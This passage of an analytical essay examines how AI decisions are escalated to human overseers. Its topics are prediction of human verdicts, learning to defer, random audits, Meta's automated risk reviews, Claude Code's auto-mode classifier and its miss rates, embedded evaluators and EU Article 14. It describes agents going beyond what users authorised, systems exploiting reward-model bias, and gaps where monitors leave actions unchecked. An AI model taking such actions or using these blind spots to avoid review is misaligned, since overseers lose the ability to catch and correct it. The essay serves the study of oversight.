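This addresses the fourth premise, that an authority ends up hearing its own past views. The predictor's target is the opinion a person would hold after considering the arguments, much as Clark and Kastellec define the correct rule as the one the Supreme Court would choose if it had no uncertainty. A predictor that learned to predict that opinion could tell people something they did not already think.

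But Hubinger plans to discard the challenger after training and use only the predictor. People would then get the forecast without the arguments behind it, and would have little way to tell whether it was right. Hubinger accepts that yes-or-no answers alone might not be very useful and describes a version that predicts the person's full written answer. He also concedes that the process could settle on a false answer if the person finds false arguments more convincing than true ones.

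The experiments so far do not test the central idea, that a model can learn to predict a well-informed person's verdict. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) used the same model as predictor and challenger and had no human judge. It compared the model's first answer to each question with its answer after up to ten rounds of argument. Average changes in accuracy for three families of models ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 10. The results show that objections can help a model correct its answers. All the questions had two possible answers, and no challenger was deliberately deceptive.

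*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows why the rounds of reply matter. In its example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. A persuasive claim raises a reader's estimate to 40 percent, and added context lowers it to 20 percent. If the reader rewards information by its immediate effect, a seller earns twice as much for the claim alone as for the claim with its context, so an informed seller will leave the context out. A later round lets someone earn a reward by supplying it. The paper extends market making to choices with more than two options, but describes its mechanism as imperfect.

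### The case for prediction

All these designs take up human time, and prediction saves it. The training data for the Reddit project took thousands of hours of raters' work. At one minute each, a million comparisons would take one person more than eight working years. Elasky and colleagues add that human labels often arrive after the system they describe has changed.

A good reward model can also predict a rater's judgments about as well as another rater can. On summaries of news articles, the Reddit project's larger reward model agreed with raters 66.5 percent of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9 percent of the time. Replacing one rater with the model would therefore barely reduce agreement, and the model's judgments do not vary with fatigue or the time of day.

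However, a consistent model also repeats its mistakes. The same reward model was biased towards long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. One rater's preference for length would tend to be diluted by other raters' different preferences, whereas a reward model applies the same bias to every answer, so a system in training can learn to exploit it.

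Predicting human verdicts is therefore easiest to defend when training optimizes only weakly for the score and people regularly check the results. Prediction also saves less work when it replaces human review of a single written critique rather than a full debate, because the person would have only one objection to read and check.

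## Which AI decisions are sent up to a person

People who oversee an AI system can check only a small part of what it does, so they need a way to choose which decisions to review. Engineers use the term "escalation" for when a machine or a junior reviewer passes a decision to someone with more authority. An AI system often predicts whether its overseer would approve an action. It goes ahead if approval looks almost certain and escalates the decision otherwise, so the overseer reasons only about the escalated cases.

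### When to ask

Asking takes the overseer's time and delays the work. Acting without asking costs nothing if the overseer would have approved, but it can do a lot of harm if not. The standard rule is to ask when:

(1 − predicted chance of approval) × cost of a wrong action > cost of asking

Suppose asking a person carries a loss of 2 and a wrong action carries a loss of 100. The expected loss from acting equals the loss from asking when the chance of disapproval is 2 percent, so the system asks whenever its predicted chance of approval is below 98 percent. If a wrong action would delete a customer database and carry a loss of 1,000, the system should ask below 99.8 percent. If the loss would be only 4, the system should ask below 50 percent.

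The rule assumes that people answer correctly when asked. If they notice only half of the wrong actions sent to them, asking prevents only half of the harm, and the threshold falls from 98 to 96 percent. Fewer cases are therefore worth sending to people who check less carefully.

"Learning to defer", a method that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018, trains a system to choose which decisions to send to a person. Each training case comes with the correct answer and a human expert's answer. Training penalises the system's mistakes when it answers for itself and the expert's mistakes when it defers, and may add a penalty for using the expert's time. The system therefore learns where the expert would do better, as well as where it is unsure itself.

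An AI system might have a 90 percent chance of reading one scan correctly and a 70 percent chance with another, while a doctor has a 97 percent chance with the first and a 65 percent chance with the second. The system should send the doctor the first scan, because the doctor is more likely than the system to read that one correctly. A rule based only on the system's confidence would send the second.

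This training needs expert answers on every kind of case, including those the system will later handle alone, and a record of which answers were correct. Developers of AI agents often know only what the overseer approved, and an overseer who approves out of habit will teach the system that harmful actions are acceptable.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Suppose a system considers 10,000 actions in a month. It escalates 500 to a person and carries out the other 9,500 by itself. If people would have refused 1 percent of the 9,500, those 95 actions go ahead without anyone seeing them.

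The system did well by the rule's standard, because asking about all 9,500 actions would have cost 19,000, while the 95 wrong ones cost 9,500. But nobody knows that the true error rate is 1 percent, and the overseer would see the same 500 requests if it were 5 percent. In that case, 475 actions would be wrong, at a cost of 47,500, and the system should have asked about all 9,500.

Retraining may not fix this, because people only answer questions about cases where the system was unsure. If it is wrongly sure that users never mind losing old log files, it doesn't ask about them and never gets the answer that would correct it. The system does learn to stop asking unnecessary questions, because each one brings an approval. The range of cases it asks about can therefore shrink easily, but grows only if a refusal in one case makes the system more careful in similar ones. The la Caixa Foundation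 has the same problem with the grant proposals that its screening removes.

A random audit partly addresses this by sending a person a sample of the actions the system was sure about. A 2 percent audit of the 9,500 would cover 190 actions and find about two of the 95 wrong ones, with a 15 percent chance of finding none. Even if it finds exactly two, the true number of wrong actions could plausibly be from about a dozen to 360. An audit of this size would miss most of the 95 errors, but it would probably reveal a badly overconfident system. For example, if people would have refused 5 percent of the actions, the audit would find nine or ten of them.

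### Meta's product reviews

For years, teams of reviewers at Meta assessed whether planned features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. People did almost all of these reviews, and a product team could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. They also debated how a change could have unforeseen effects or be misused. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents to describe this process and the company's plan to automate up to 90 percent of it.

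The new process has four steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it then receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements before launch.
4. Human reviewers examine some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback, but they no longer do so by default. The product team decides whether to involve them.

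The people who decide whether to escalate therefore bear the burden of asking but only some of the harm from a mistake. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Suppose a harmful launch does 100 units of harm to the public but only 10 to the team, and asking for a human review does 2 units of harm to the team. The team will ask when it thinks the chance of approval is below 80 percent, although the public would want it to ask below 98 percent. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

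Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions on projects that people did not assess. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

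*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) is Meta's own account of the system in use. Michel Protti, who oversees compliance and privacy for Meta's products, writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms. AI now does much of that work. It also scans proposals and code for problems before testing begins, when they are probably easier to fix. In most cases AI makes a first pass, and experts check its work for accuracy and concentrate on the newest and most serious questions.

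Protti doesn't say whether the experts double-check every decision or only a sample. Meta's published accounts give no error rate or audit results. If the company conducts 30,000 reviews a year, automates 90 percent of them, and wronglyclears 1 percent of the automated ones by a reviewer's standards, then 270 projects a year go ahead that a reviewer would have objected to. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the real number is closer to 27 or 2,700.

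The case fits only part of the argument about prediction. The AI appears to apply policies and legal requirements, and neither account describes it as predicting what Meta's reviewers or executives would decide, so it does not necessarily repeat the executives' own views to them. But it replaces much of the reasoning that people below them used to do. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, points out that risk assessments sometimes lead a company to change course altogether. Besides showing a team how to launch a feature, as a list of requirements does, a reviewer could argue that Meta should not launch it.

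### Coding agents that approve their own actions

In a coding agent, a language model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that makes most of these decisions for the user:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead automatically. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule.
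2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges everything else, including commands and requests to websites. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. The user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, though the agent may ask sooner.

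The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. The second judgement is a prediction about the user, who is the final authority. The user may never have to consider the actions the classifier allows, or many of those it blocks.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that users were doing little careful review before the change. They approved 97 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate proves little by itself, but an experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, telling them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session,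 the researchers replaced a permission request with one for an obviously dangerous command. The table compares the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 13.6 percent. If the testers had also checked the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only six. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the testers and auto mode seem to have missed some of the same things. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

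If the catch rate is 13.6 percent and the costs are still 2 and 100, then under the escalation rule, asking is worthwhile only when the predicted chance of approval is below about 85 percent.

However, the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer responsible for a company's database might check much more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems that customers use.

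Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. It also leaves out harmful sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

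### What the error rates leave out

Anthropic publishes error rates for the classifier, which makes auto mode easier to assess than Meta's reviews. On 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 to about 30 percent.

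The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the 17 percent leaves out the errors that are hardest to see. As more people use auto mode, fewer will refuse actions one by one, and this source of test cases may shrink. Anthropic can replace some of the lost cases with ones from paid testers and later reviews.

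Error rates also vary greatly with the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do it. In such cases, the user could have explained in a few seconds what they wanted.

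People also seem to think harder when an agent asks about their aims. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of its plans and 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some users probably rejected a plan just to ask for small changes, but even those rejections gave the agent information that only the user had. An agent that asked about its plan and left most individual commands to the classifier would use people's attention where it matters most.

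Fixed rules can protect against confident errors in the most serious cases. In auto mode, the classifier is supposed to never approve an action that sends code or secrets to an outside service, even if it is confident that the user would approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule still depends on the classifier recognising that an action is forbidden.

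### Audits by tired people

A random audit is the most direct remedy for the blind spot because it collects human answers on decisions the system was sure about, but its value depends on how well people check. The table again uses the 9,500 automatic actions, of which 95 are wrong, to compare careful auditors with auditors who do no better than Anthropic's testers.

| Share audited | Actions checked | Errors found by careful auditors | Errors found at a 13.6% catch rate |
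|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 950 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4,750 | 47.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 9,500 | 95 | 13 |

Careful checks of one action in seven would find as many errors as careless checks of every action, so an organisation with few reviewers should prefer a few careful checks. It can also measure how careful its reviewers are by hiding known errors among the cases, as Anthropic's researchers did. Without that measurement, an audit that finds no errors could mean that the system is good or that the reviewers have stopped looking for them.

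Auditing dangerous kinds of action more often also helps. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 actions affect shared databases and include 40 of the 95 errors. A random audit of 190 of those 500 would find about 15 errors, compared with about two if the 190 were drawn from all 9,500. The organisation would still need some random checks on the other 9,000, or it would stop detecting errors there.

Audits can happen after the action, so they need not delay anyone. That matters to users, since the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. But an audit can't restore a deleted database, so someone has to check irreversible actions beforehand and accept the delay.

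### Hidden forecasts, arguments and dissent

A reviewer who sees that the system is 99 percent sure may approve the action because of automation bias, so it helps to hide the forecast until the reviewer has recorded an answer. But reviewers can still infer that the system was unsure about a case if they know it was escalated. An organisation could solve this by mixing the 190 audited actions with the 500 escalated ones. The system would have been confident about more than a quarter of the mixed actions, and reviewers could not tell which. Hiding a good forecast also withholds useful information, so reviewers may take longer and make some avoidable mistakes.

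The system could also send the reviewer an argument for each side. For an agent's request to delete some old copies of a project, the argument in favor might be that the user had asked for a tidy-up, and the argument against that the copies were on a shared server and might belong to colleagues. Reading both would take longer than reading a percentage, but less time than working out the situation from scratch. The reviewer would also have a specific reason to refuse, which people often lack when they click through requests.

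The arguments may also mislead. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. When the researchers included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on the test of dangerous actions. That classifier was a model, and it received arguments only from the agent proposing the action. In the debate experiments with people, accuracy improved when advisers argued for both sides but not when one adviser argued for a single side, so the opposing argument may be essential.

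Recording dissent is less burdensome than either method because it causes no delay unless someone acts on the objection. If two reviewers approve a product and a third objects, the organisation can go ahead but keep the objection with the decision. The executives then know why someone disagreed, and if the product later causes harm, they can check the record to see whether anyone foresaw the reason. But reviewers need to have examined the case and to trust that an objection won't damage their careers.

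People outside the organisation can also record a separate judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems that automate research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They also tried to mark where their conclusions depended on evidence that the public could not see, which helps readers tell which conclusions they must take partly on trust.

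### Evaluators the company cannot veto

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

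Favourable reports are more informative because companies cannot veto critical ones. If a company could, its published reports would be favourable whether it had few problems or many. The power to redact creates a weaker version of this problem, since a company could remove the evidence for a criticism even if it could not remove the criticism itself.

Six people cannot check thousands of individual actions, but they can ask how a company chooses which actions people check, whether it audits the rest, and whether its error rates come from a fair sample. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because serious risks can arise while a company uses the model internally and often depend on the company's procedures. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is preparing to become an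 embedded evaluator.

A month before Anthropic announced the October arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small, Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave, and the two organisations were too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The freedom to publish answers some of this criticism, because METR can inform the public even if it can't give Anthropic orders, but it doesn't address the concerns about METR's size and social ties.

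Money could also affect evaluators' independence. An evaluator who needs a company's next contract has the same reason as Prendergast's worker to guess what the client wants to hear. Anthropic's stated criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company. But when Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

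### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some that help judges research and apply the law, but this requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July 2026, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

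The amendments left the oversight duty unchanged. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. These measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

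Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which decisions a person must see or require a random audit of the rest, although other parts of the Act require providers to monitor their systems after sale. A company could train its overseers well and give them a stop button, but still send them only the cases in which the system had low confidence. Being aware of automation bias wouldn't help the overseers catch mistakes in decisions they never saw.

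The Act's strictest requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Every match that leads to action therefore gets human review, however confident the system is, but matches the system misses go unchecked. The Act doesn't forbid the two reviewers to confer or to see how confident the system was, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than two independent judgments. It allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.
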